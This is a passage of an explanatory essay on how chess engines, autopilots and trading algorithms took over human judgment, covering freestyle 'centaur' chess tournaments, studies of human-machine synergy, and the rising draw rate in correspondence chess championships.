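# Human judgment after automation: evidence from chess engines, autopilots and trading algorithms

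## How machines overtook people at chess, flying and trading

In chess, airline flying and securities trading, machines took over work that had depended on trained human judgment. Chess programs overtook the best players around the turn of the century and have kept improving since. Autopilots and flight computers steer airliners for most of nearly every flight. On the large stock exchanges, software posts most of the prices and sends most of the orders. Grandmasters still earn a living, two pilots still sit in the cockpit, and banks and funds still employ traders. People have long disputed what these professionals add to the result, and the same question now comes up wherever AI systems reach the level of skilled workers.

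### Four jobs inside a judgment

Part of the dispute comes from treating judgment as one job, when it includes at least four. The first is evaluating how good a position, action or plan is, as distinct from carrying it out. The second is checking that evaluation. The third is handling exceptions, the cases that the usual method does not fit. The fourth is setting goals and limits, which means deciding what counts as success and what nobody may do to achieve it.

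An airline crew flying toward a thunderstorm deals with evaluation, checking, exceptions and limits within a few minutes. The crew evaluates a detour by working out how much fuel it would use, then checks the answer against the fuel gauges. If the destination airport closes, the crew has to handle an exception. The limit is the rule that a jet must land with about thirty minutes of fuel in reserve, which regulators set long before the flight.

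Machines can take over one of these jobs decades before the next. The work left to people at a given time is the human residue, and it differs a good deal between chess, flying and trading.

### Chess

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a number for how well each side stands. A classical engine searches through the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, which produces a branching tree. A scoring function then rates the positions at the ends of the branches, and the program works back from these scores to the first move by assuming that each side always picks what is best for itself. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of this work. Suppose one move guarantees a score of +0.3, and the first reply it examines to a second move already brings the score down to −1.0. The program can drop the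 second move without looking at any other reply.

For decades, the scoring function was human chess knowledge expressed as numbers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading free engine, worked at the time. Experts had listed features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature had a weight, which the developers tuned partly by hand, and the score was the weighted sum. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first played out any pending captures.

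Silver and colleagues at the Google company DeepMind replaced all this with a neural network called AlphaZero, which takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Given only the rules, it started with random play and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet it won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match between them. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a later DeepMind network played strongly without looking any moves ahead, reaching a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess.

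Stockfish's developers took a middle course in August 2020, keeping the alpha-beta search but replacing the scoring function with a small neural network, as they explained in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They removed the handcrafted function altogether in 2023, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that no newer version has an evaluation people can interpret. A grandmaster checking the program's judgment could once look up how many points it had given for a weak king, but now has only an overall score and the line of moves behind it.

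Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. The same formula can be used to estimate a rating difference from results. In one of the tests of August 2020, the new Stockfish evaluation played 60,000 games against the old one, winning 24,193, drawing 27,264 and losing 8,543. Its score of 63 per cent corresponds to a lead of 93 points. *PAWN* (2026) gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish, from 2008, and 3692 for Stockfish 18. At those ratings, the older program would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against the newer one.

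Engines and people play in separate rating pools, so subtracting a world champion's rating from Stockfish's does not give an exact gap. Ratings also measure only relative strength, so they do not change if everyone improves by the same amount. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games and found that draws rose from about 24 to 28 per cent after 2020 while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Draws are more common between stronger players, so the most likely explanation is that players improved together with the help of better engines. However, the data do not show who used an engine, and the pandemic interrupted play around the same time.

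Chess programs overtook unaided human players somewhere between 1997 and 2006. In 1988 the program Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The 1997 win was limited evidence that machines were stronger, because it came from a single match on special hardware, under conditions that Kasparov disputed. In 2002 and 2003, three matches between top players and commercially available programs ended level. The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. A year later the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to a program running on an ordinary computer and did not win a game.

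People kept playing because tournaments ban engines, but they later came to defer to engines on which player has the better position. According to Ben-Moshe and Genesove, players continued to doubt engine evaluations of closed, strategic positions until Stockfish 12 appeared in September 2020. After that, a player preparing for a game could treat the engine's move as best and spend the time understanding it. Engines have kept improving, and the Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points for Stockfish 19 over its predecessor.

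### Flying

An autopilot has a much simpler task than a chess engine. The pilot sets a target, such as a heading of 270 degrees or an altitude of 5,000 feet. The equipment compares the target with the instrument readings, computes the bank or pitch needed to close the difference, and moves the control surfaces with small motors. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009) for pilots of light aircraft, explains that a component called the flight director does the computing and the autopilot itself moves the control surfaces. A pilot can therefore also switch off the autopilot and follow the flight director's cues by hand.

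An autopilot does not evaluate the target it is given. According to the FAA, an aircraft in heading mode will hold the selected heading until it runs out of fuel. If the pilot asks for a climb that the engine cannot sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. Many airliners have protections against that particular mistake, but the same principle applies to them.

An airliner's flight management system sits one level above the autopilot. *Flight Management Systems* lists its functions as including navigation, flight planning, trajectory prediction, route optimization and guidance. Before departure, the crew enters the route, the aircraft's weight and a cost index, a number for how much the airline values time against fuel. The computer uses these to calculate speeds, the climb, the point at which to begin the descent, and the arrival time. *Automatic Flight*, an entry in the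 online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, distinguishes two ways of using the equipment. In strategic operation, the crew programs the flight management system and lets it steer the aircraft. In tactical operation, the crew enters targets directly on the autopilot panel, as when a controller orders an unplanned turn.

Cockpit automation took over control and routine planning, but not all of the pilot's judgment. Crews still decide whether to go, whether to fly round a storm, when to abandon a landing and where to divert. They fly almost every take-off by hand. Under the FAA's procedure for using an autopilot, the pilot specifies the track, confirms that the right mode has engaged and that the aircraft is following the track, and stays ready to take over. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets up and watches the machine that does the work, and can override it. Pilots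 following the procedure should either leave the autopilot alone or disconnect it, because pilots who tried to help it by pushing on the controls have caused it to trim against them as far as it would go, and some of these flights ended in crashes.

Flight automation developed over decades, with no single turning point like Deep Blue's victory in chess. In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser to a crowd in Paris by flying past with his hands off the controls. In 1947 a US military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight in 1965. That technique led to routine landings in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye, which is the clearest case of a machine outperforming an unaided pilot. In 1982 the Boeing 767 entered service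 with a flight management system and a crew of two, without the flight engineer that earlier large jets had carried.

By then, hand-flying in cruise had become the exception. Regulators later required equipment that holds altitude automatically when they halved the vertical spacing between aircraft at cruising altitudes, over the North Atlantic from 1997 and in US airspace from 2005. Crews and their airlines still make the wider evaluation of whether a flight should continue to its planned airport in the current weather, so there is no comparable date for when machines took it over.

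### Trading

One kind of trading software, the execution algorithm, carries out a decision that somebody has already made. If a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day, placing the whole order at once would push up the price. The algorithm therefore splits the order into small pieces and works out when to send each one, to which exchange and at what price. A common version follows the usual pattern of the day's trading. If 15 per cent of the day's volume normally changes hands in the first half-hour, it buys about 15,000 shares in that time. The fund's manager chooses the share, the quantity, the deadline and often a maximum price.

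A market-making algorithm continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the difference between the two prices. If it computes a fair value of $50.00, it may bid $49.99 and ask $50.01. After a run of purchases it lowers both prices, which attracts buyers and discourages further sellers. It risks losing money to traders with newer information, so it must revise its quotes within a tiny fraction of a second of any news, which no person can do by hand. People design the pricing model, decide how much money to risk, cap the number of shares the program may hold, and can shut it down.

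Trading firms and exchanges used machines to carry messages before they used them to set prices. When Nasdaq opened in 1971, it showed dealers' quotations on a screen, but people still decided the quotes and traded by telephone. From 1976 the New York Stock Exchange sent small orders electronically to the specialists, the dealers who ran the market in each share on its floor. In 2001 researchers at IBM put software agents and people into the same laboratory auction, and the agents made larger profits. This experiment is the closest equivalent in trading to a match between person and machine, but it is a weak one because the laboratory market was far simpler than a real one and real firms keep their results private.

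Automated trading became the default in US stock markets during the 2000s. In 2001 US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions, which reduced the margins that human dealers relied on. In 2005 the US securities regulator adopted rules that favoured exchanges whose quotes computers could access immediately. By 2009 high-frequency firms, which trade by algorithm at very short intervals, accounted for more than half of US share volume, by common estimates. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic, trading continued electronically. As in aviation, people still do part of the job. Many funds employ them to decide what to own, even where computers then handle the orders.

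### Augmentation and synergy

Whether people add anything depends on the comparison. Let P(H) be the performance of the person alone, P(A) that of the machine alone and P(H+A) that of the two together. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, set out the two tests in this notation. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it:

P(H+A) > P(H)

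Synergy means that the pair beats whichever of its members is the stronger:

P(H+A) > max{P(H), P(A)}

In a hypothetical test of 100 chess positions, each with one best move, a good player alone finds 60 of these moves and an engine alone finds 90. The player then sees the engine's choice in each position and may override it with another move, which the player does 14 times. Two of these overrides repair an engine error and twelve spoil a correct move, so the pair finds 90 + 2 − 12 = 80 best moves. This is augmentation, because the player finds 20 more with the engine's help. Anyone who wanted the best moves should still use the engine alone, which finds ten more than the pair. Synergy would require overrides that repair more moves than they spoil.

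Research on AI assistance shows the same pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the comparisons could not show whether the combination beat both the person and the AI working separately. In those 171, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), had found much the same for mostly older kinds of AI. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one task.

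### Five views of what is left

People who look back on these histories have drawn five conclusions about the human judge.

- A person with a machine beats the machine alone, as admirers of a 2005 freestyle chess tournament, where players could use any engines they liked, have long maintained.
- The human contribution shrinks to nothing as the machine improves, and the flood of draws in correspondence chess, which allows engines, is a sign that this has already happened there.
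- People move from doing the task to monitoring the machine and handling the exceptions.
- People keep a role on paper that they can no longer perform reliably, because watching is hard and skills decay without practice.
- People hand over the evaluations but keep the goals, the limits and the responsibility, an arrangement that the Flash Crash of 2010, a collapse and recovery of US share prices within minutes, put under strain.

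## The view that a person with a machine beats the machine alone

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov began playing chess with a computer's help. *How To Become A Centaur* dates the first such game to 1998. Chess players call this pairing a centaur. The person and the machine decide together, but the person makes the final choice.

Kasparov took his main evidence from a 2005 tournament in which he did not play. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he called the combination of human strategic guidance and a computer's tactical sharpness overwhelming. He summarized the result as "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", a passage reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). He added that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an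 inferior process.

The summary combines the claim that the pair achieves synergy with the claim that the way people organise their work with the machine matters more than how well they play chess. The evidence for the second claim turned out to be much firmer.

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the idea a wider audience in his book *Average Is Over*. He restated it in a blog post, Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), on the condition that the human knows what he is doing. He wrote that in ninety-minute games the best teams were better than programs alone around 2008, but that this might no longer hold by 2013 or 2014. In games of a minute or less, he added, people had contributed nothing for some time. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* applies the chess record to the professions, predicting that patients will think it unprofessional for a doctor to treat them without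 consulting an AI.

### The 2005 tournament

The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament was named after its sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and its organiser, the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. Entrants played online and could get help from engines, databases, books, friends or grandmasters. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Forty-eight entrants from twenty countries played in the May qualifier, and eleven advanced to an eight-round main event, where titled players and the leading computer teams joined them. The best eight then played four-game knock-out matches for a first prize of $10,000.

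The favourites were two Hydra machines, which the sponsor's team had built with special chess hardware. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version played without human involvement and came 24th in the main event, with 3½ points out of 8. A 32-processor version, with a person who could intervene, came 16th with 4 points. The half-point difference is poor evidence about the person's value, because the larger machine had twice the processors and ran software the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested.

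An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, both times a point ahead of the field. Spectators suspected a grandmaster was behind it, perhaps Kasparov, who denied it.

Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only unattended machine among the eight, Dieb Fritz, ran on a four-processor server and lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) prints one of their games. By move 17, two of the machine's central pawns were fixed on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which restricted the bishop, and Kosyrev traded pieces until he reached an ending in which this mattered. The annotator judged this a human plan, arguing that no engine could look so far ahead. ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster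 with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

Four days later, ZackS won the final 2½–1½ against just such a pairing, the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov working with computers and a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then revealed that ZackS was a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated just under 1400. Some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 points stronger. By the Elo formula, a player at that disadvantage and without a computer would score about a third of a point in 100 games.

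### How the winners chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs, the slowest a 1.6 GHz Pentium, and relied mostly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each difficult move, they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or from the moves the engines agreed on. They then divided the candidates between them, and each explored a few lines on the computers. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

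Much of the work took place before the games. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the ChessBase server, and the two said that one of their strengths was knowing in detail how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. They also claimed to get around the horizon effect, in which an engine that searches a certain number of moves ahead misses consequences just beyond that limit. A person can play the moves out on the board and have the engine search again from there.

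The third game of the final shows how these parts worked together. Dobrov had countered their usual line against his Sicilian Defence with preparation aimed at them, so they switched to a variation Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 they chose the more common of two orders for moving the bishop and castling, expecting Dobrov to reply quickly and enter a line they had analysed. When he began taking two or three minutes a move, they concluded that he did not know the line. A pawn advance on move 16 came from a correspondence game Stephen had found some months earlier. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

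On move 23, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The team chose a queen move instead because it would force Black to misplace his queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They made the pawn move one turn later. A few moves after that, Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as slightly better, but the team kept to their plan, and Dobrov resigned on move 58.

Black may already have been lost in practice by move 18, as Stephen thought, so the win does not prove that the winners' queen move was better than the engines' choice. The game is better evidence for the value of preparation and of guessing what a human opponent would do. The winners also admitted that their method had limits. In very complicated positions they ran out of time to settle questions the engines left open, and in one match they argued over a move, chose badly and wasted a promising position.

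### Unattended engines in later events

Seven more PAL/CSS tournaments took place by 2008. The second, in spring 2006, had faster games, and four of its eight finalists were engines playing alone. Zor_Champ, a team from the United Arab Emirates, won it using Hydra, whose special hardware had not been enough to win in 2005. The organisers lengthened the games again for the third event to give the human partners more time for analysis.

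Human-led teams won the third and fourth events. A team around Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, and the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow won the third. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, Arno Nickel (2006), a correspondence grandmaster who also promoted the format, described an arms race in hardware among the finalists but credited the players' positional ideas for the decisive games. His report also records mistakes that came from having people involved. One finalist twice released the mouse over the wrong square, and the first slip turned an equal position into a lost one.

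The fullest test of an unattended engine came in 2007, when Sujay Jagannathan entered Rybka, running on 32 processors, in the sixth event as Mission Control. He had used similar hardware under another name in the fifth event, where the machine reached the ten-player final but came second to last after software faults and lost connections. In the main stage of the sixth event, Mission Control finished first among 112 participants with 6½ out of 8. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the participants let their engines play automatically, and that five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only entries. Unattended engines therefore qualified at about the same rate as centaurs.

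In the final, however, Rajlich's team won with 6 points out of 9 and Mission Control came sixth with 4, according to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). In the first round, a centaur called Flyingfatman led Mission Control into a sharp, well-known opening, then castled at a point where the engine's opening book, the store of moves it plays without calculating, had no reply. The engine kept playing fast. Three moves later Flyingfatman, playing White, made a bishop move that worked only because White could give up a rook for a knight six moves after that. Mission Control did not detect this sacrifice until it was too late.

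Opponents in a final know which engine they will face and can prepare for its habits, which probably explains much of the gap between the engine's two results. The labels are also imprecise. Klosterfrau, one of the three entries that tied for second place, had played only two of its nine games as a centaur. When Nickel met Mission Control in the main stage, he could not tell whether he was facing a person or a program.

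Anson Williams, an English centaur player, won the seventh event. ChessBase reported that by the eighth, in April 2008, draws in the main stage had risen from about 50 to 55 per cent, and games of 30 moves or fewer had doubled to a fifth of the total.

Six years later, the Freestyle Battle of 2014 had fewer players but many more rounds. Thirty invited players each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game and 15 seconds a move. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted sixteen who always played as centaurs, two who always left the game to an engine, and twelve who did some of each. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unattended engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. Their score of 53½–42½ corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20½ points (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle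 Battle 2014*, 2014).

### A skill that is not chess skill

Tournament results alone do not show how much the person contributed and how much the computer did. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, addressed this by following the same people through three kinds of chess. In conventional games they played unaided. In centaur games they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games the program chose every move, but people still selected the program, adjusted its settings and prepared its opening book. The sample covered 112 players from 39 national federations and games from 2000 to 2017.

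For each format the researchers estimated how a player's ordinary chess rating affected the odds of winning rather than drawing:

ln[P(win) / P(draw)] = a + b × rating + controls

The coefficient b is the change in the log odds for each extra rating point. A parallel equation covered losing rather than drawing. The controls included the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the player's age and the time allowed. A further version of the analysis added a measure of how well the player had done in earlier centaur or engine tournaments.

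| Coefficient (p-value) | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Chess rating, win | 0.0048 (<0.001) | 0.0001 (0.80) | −0.0208 (0.60) |
| Chess rating, loss | −0.0040 (<0.001) | −0.0009 (0.04) | −0.0273 (0.78) |
| Record in the same format, win | – | 0.0216 (<0.001) | 0.0366 (0.76) |
| Record in the same format, loss | – | −0.0084 (0.15) | −0.4232 (0.04) |

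In conventional chess, 100 extra rating points raised the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 60 per cent. In centaur chess, the same advantage raised those odds by about 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero, and had only a small effect on losses. But a player whose record in earlier centaur events was one standard deviation above the average was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win.

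Strong chess players were not especially successful with engines. Chess rating had no clear relation to centaur record (p = 0.34) and a weakly negative one to engine record (p = 0.06). Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994. These findings fit the case of Cramton and Stephen well and are the best support for Kasparov's claim about process.

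The study by Krakowski and colleagues is weaker support for synergy. It compares how well centaurs did against other players in centaur tournaments, and people could differ widely in how well they work with an engine even if most of them made its play worse. A good record might also partly reflect fewer mouse slips or a faster computer, since the study did not control for hardware. Krakowski and colleagues did add the engine's own rating for the 499 centaur games where they had it, and found no effect on wins or losses, but the same engine plays better on a faster computer.

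Using past results to predict later results can also be circular, so the researchers replaced past results with the number of different engines a player had used before. They found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. They also analyzed 2005 to 2008 separately, because strong chess players later drifted away from the format, and found the same pattern. The estimates for engine chess remain fragile because they are based on only 122 games.

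### Few events, unequal machines

The whole case rests on a handful of online tournaments. ZackS won the final by a single game out of four, a margin common between equal sides. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole run, because the team had scored 12½ out of 15 before the knock-out matches. Its later results were more ordinary. On the freestyle rating list that Nickel published in July 2007, ZackS ranked 33rd of 118, with a rating of 2616 from 65 games. Rajlich's team had 2740, and the unattended Mission Control had 2716, though from only 17 games. ZackS came 54th in the main stage of the sixth event. Cramton reached the final of the eighth under a new name, so the two had real skill, but other teams caught up with whatever advantage their process had in 2005.

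The 2014 figures compare centaurs with engines directly, but they favour the centaurs, who had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. Centaurs scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their lead from 40 Elo points to about 30. If centaurs and engines were equally strong, a lead of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight.

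Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, worked around the small number of games by grading moves instead of results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he used Stockfish 4 to examine 850 freestyle performances from the eight PAL/CSS events and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The matching result favours centaurs, but it measures agreement with a later engine. Average error is more closely tied to who wins, but that comparison includes computer matches played with more time per move.

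Cramton and Stephen used three household computers and finished far above Hydra, which ran on 16 processors, so raw speed cannot explain their success. Hardware seems to have mattered more in 2014. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine, Cryptic, on some of the most powerful hardware in the field. In 30 games against centaurs, Cryptic won four, lost four and drew the rest. All of the centaurs' lead came from the other 66 games, in which they scored 58 per cent. In some of those games, a regular centaur player had other obligations that evening and left an engine running, so the results don't show the best that a machine alone could do.

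The effect of opening preparation is harder to isolate. Nickel observed that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished when they did not get one. Opening preparation is human work, but the owner of an unattended engine can do it too, and the engine-only entries all used opening books that somebody had chosen or built. A defender of centaurs can fairly reply that these engines also had human help. The tournaments compared people who intervened during the game with people who had finished their work beforehand, and intervening added little to the choice of moves.

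### Whether software could do the coaching

A more serious objection is that a program could do most of what Cramton and Stephen did during a game. They collected the moves that several engines preferred, searched each one further, and spent more time where the engines disagreed. A better engine could also make this procedure unnecessary.

A game from the Freestyle Battle shows how computing time can replace human guidance. On move 34, Black had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and the player trusted them and missed it. When Nickel later tested the position on a four-core PC, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to begin to rate the check above other moves, while Stockfish found it in three. When he first entered the check and the next few natural moves by hand, Stockfish found the key rook sacrifice within about half a minute. A person who suspected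 the check was strong could therefore have saved a few minutes with Stockfish or more than an hour with Houdini, but that saving shrinks as computers get faster and search improves.

The same happened in opening preparation. In TalkChess' *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a 2017 freestyle tournament, Thomas Zipproth described Cerebellum, an opening book that he extended by having the computer calculate new lines. He wrote that for about a year and a half, calculation had been able to solve nearly every opening problem he gave it, except for blocked positions, fortresses and a few endings. In TalkChess' *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, one participant estimated the standings after 20 rounds. Among players with a full set of games, two entries listed as engines led with performance ratings of 2600 and 2594, followed by two centaurs with 2589 and 2588. Gaps that small are not meaningful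 when 85 to 90 per cent of the games end in draws. The participant still thought that centaurs played slightly better, but called the choice between the two more a question of style than of strength.

Another player in the discussion defended the human role with two examples from his own practice. He kept an opening book in a format that the automatic mode could not use, and at critical moments, when the engines rated several moves about equally, he chose an aggressive one on a hunch that it would lead to an attack. The book needed a human only because of its file format, but choosing a move on a hunch is closer to what Kasparov meant by strategic guidance, although there was little sign in the tournament that it won extra points.

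Krakowski and colleagues offer a better reply. Even where engines chose every move, some people's entries lost less often than others', so skill in selecting and tuning the machine still mattered. If a program compares the engines, somebody still has to decide which comparison is worth making and notice when it has stopped working. This leaves people a role, but not the one they had in a centaur, because they no longer make the final choice in any position.

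*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays the writer Gwern's argument that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade and that anyone could have foreseen its end, since there was no reason for engines to stop improving. A commenter objected that games with fixed rules and no hidden information are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from exactly such a game while they liked the result.

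## The view that the human contribution falls to nothing

Correspondence chess is the best evidence for Gwern's side of that argument. Players used to mail their moves and now enter them on a server, at an average of about five days a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and its rules in force since January require every rated event to permit them (ICCF, 2026).

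Freestyle teams sometimes ran out of time before they could resolve questions the engines had left unanswered. A correspondence player can leave a computer running on one position for days, look up earlier games with the same pawn structure, and return to the position as often as needed. If people can improve on an engine's moves at all, they should be able to do so in correspondence chess.

The reason to expect that they eventually cannot is arithmetic. Let P(A) be the share of positions in which the engine alone finds the best move, r the share in which the person's override repairs an engine error, and s the share in which an override spoils a correct move. The pair's share is then

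P(H+A) = P(A) + r − s

A person can repair only the errors that the engine makes, so r can never exceed 1 − P(A). An engine that finds the best move in 90 of 100 positions leaves ten errors to repair, while one that finds it in 99 leaves only one, which the person has to pick out from 99 correct moves, some of which look just as strange. Unless people get better at leaving correct moves alone as fast as the engine improves, the best policy will eventually be never to override it.

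### Draws in the championship finals

Seventeen players usually contest the ICCF's world championship final. Each plays all the others at the same time, which makes 136 games. The Correspondence Chess League of America has published counts of wins and draws for the first 32 finals, and the ICCF's own reports cover the next two. The percentages below come from the game counts because some of the league's printed percentages are wrong. The last column gives wins known to have a cause other than play, such as a death or a clerical error. A dash means the counts do not separate these wins from the rest.

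| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn | Wins | Wins not due to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% | 63 | – |
| 10 | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% | 68 | – |
| 16 | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% | 62 | – |
| 24 | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% | 35 | at least 1 |
| 27 | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% | 16 | – |
| 30 | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% | 9 | – |
| 31 | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% | 15 | – |
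| 32 | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% | 17 | probably 14 |
| 33 | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% | 10 | 10 |
| 34 | from 2024 | about 57 finished | all | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Before engines mattered, the best player could win by a wide margin. Hans Berliner won the fifth World Correspondence Chess Championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the runner-up. From the 16th final onward, more than half the games in every final were draws, and by the 29th the share had passed 90 per cent.

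Even these figures understate the change, because most of the recent wins had little to do with chess. ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* marks one of the runner-up's wins as a default. In final 32, Steffen Bock finished last, losing 13 of his 16 games and drawing the other three. His rating of 2562 was among the highest in the field, so he probably abandoned the event. The 120 games without him produced four wins, and at least one win in the tournament came from a clerical error.

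No game in Final 33 was won in play. In late November 2023, a year after the start, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 finished games, all draws. Another participant in the same forum discussion expected that if anyone won a game, it would be because an opponent miscopied an engine's move. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died on 7 December with ten games unfinished, and the federation awarded all ten to his opponents. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that the other 126 games had all been drawn when play ended in August 2025, and that the ten players awarded wins over Dronov shared the world championship. His other six opponents missed the title because they had already drawn with him.

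In one of those draws, which lasted 15 moves, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba moved a bishop and a queen back and forth until the position repeated, and both became champions. Under the 2026 rules, adjudicators would normally decide a dead player's unfinished games on the positions reached. If they had done so in final 33, they would probably have declared most or all of the ten games drawn, which could have left every surviving player tied for first.

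The next final looks the same so far. Tani (2026) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 per cent of the games in final 34 had ended by 23 August, all in draws. The final started with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. Tani hoped to find 17 for the following final, in 2027. Interest in the game itself has held up better, and entries for the preliminaries rose by 23 per cent in 2026.

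### How Edwards won the title

Jon Edwards, an American author of more than 40 chess books, won final 32 on a tie-break. He and three other players each finished with 9 points out of 16, from two wins and fourteen draws. The tie-break adds the scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. Edwards scored 68.25 and the other three scored 68, because one of the players he beat, Miroslav Michalek, finished half a point above the players his rivals beat. Edwards's other win was against Bock, and he has said that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Since nearly everyone beat Bock, the error was probably Michalek's. Without it, Edwards would have finished half a point behind the other three.

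He nevertheless believes that he contributed a great deal, and his games are the best evidence for judging that. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes three in which he thinks a person saw further than the computers of the time.

In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, Edwards played White and the game followed a line of the Sicilian Defence from a 2014 opening manual. The manual suggested only castling for White's 21st move. Engines also recommended castling, since it left White a pawn ahead. But that line leads to an ending with queens and opposite-coloured bishops, in which Black can draw by blocking the extra pawn on dark squares, which White's bishop can't reach. Edwards instead played 21.Rb5, offering to exchange rooks. This led to an ending in which each side had a rook as well as its bishop, and White could win. The engines undervalued the move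 because the proof lay too many moves ahead. The players exchanged queens on move 32, and Black resigned after White's 77th move.

His second example is a 2017 win over Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to d3, which engines rejected because Black seems to trap a knight within four moves. One move later, however, White can sacrifice the bishop on h7 for a winning attack. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice. The engines evaluated the position as winning for White only after he had entered the moves by hand until the sacrifice was on the board, and then only after a deep search. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position about a month after the game ended and chose a different move.

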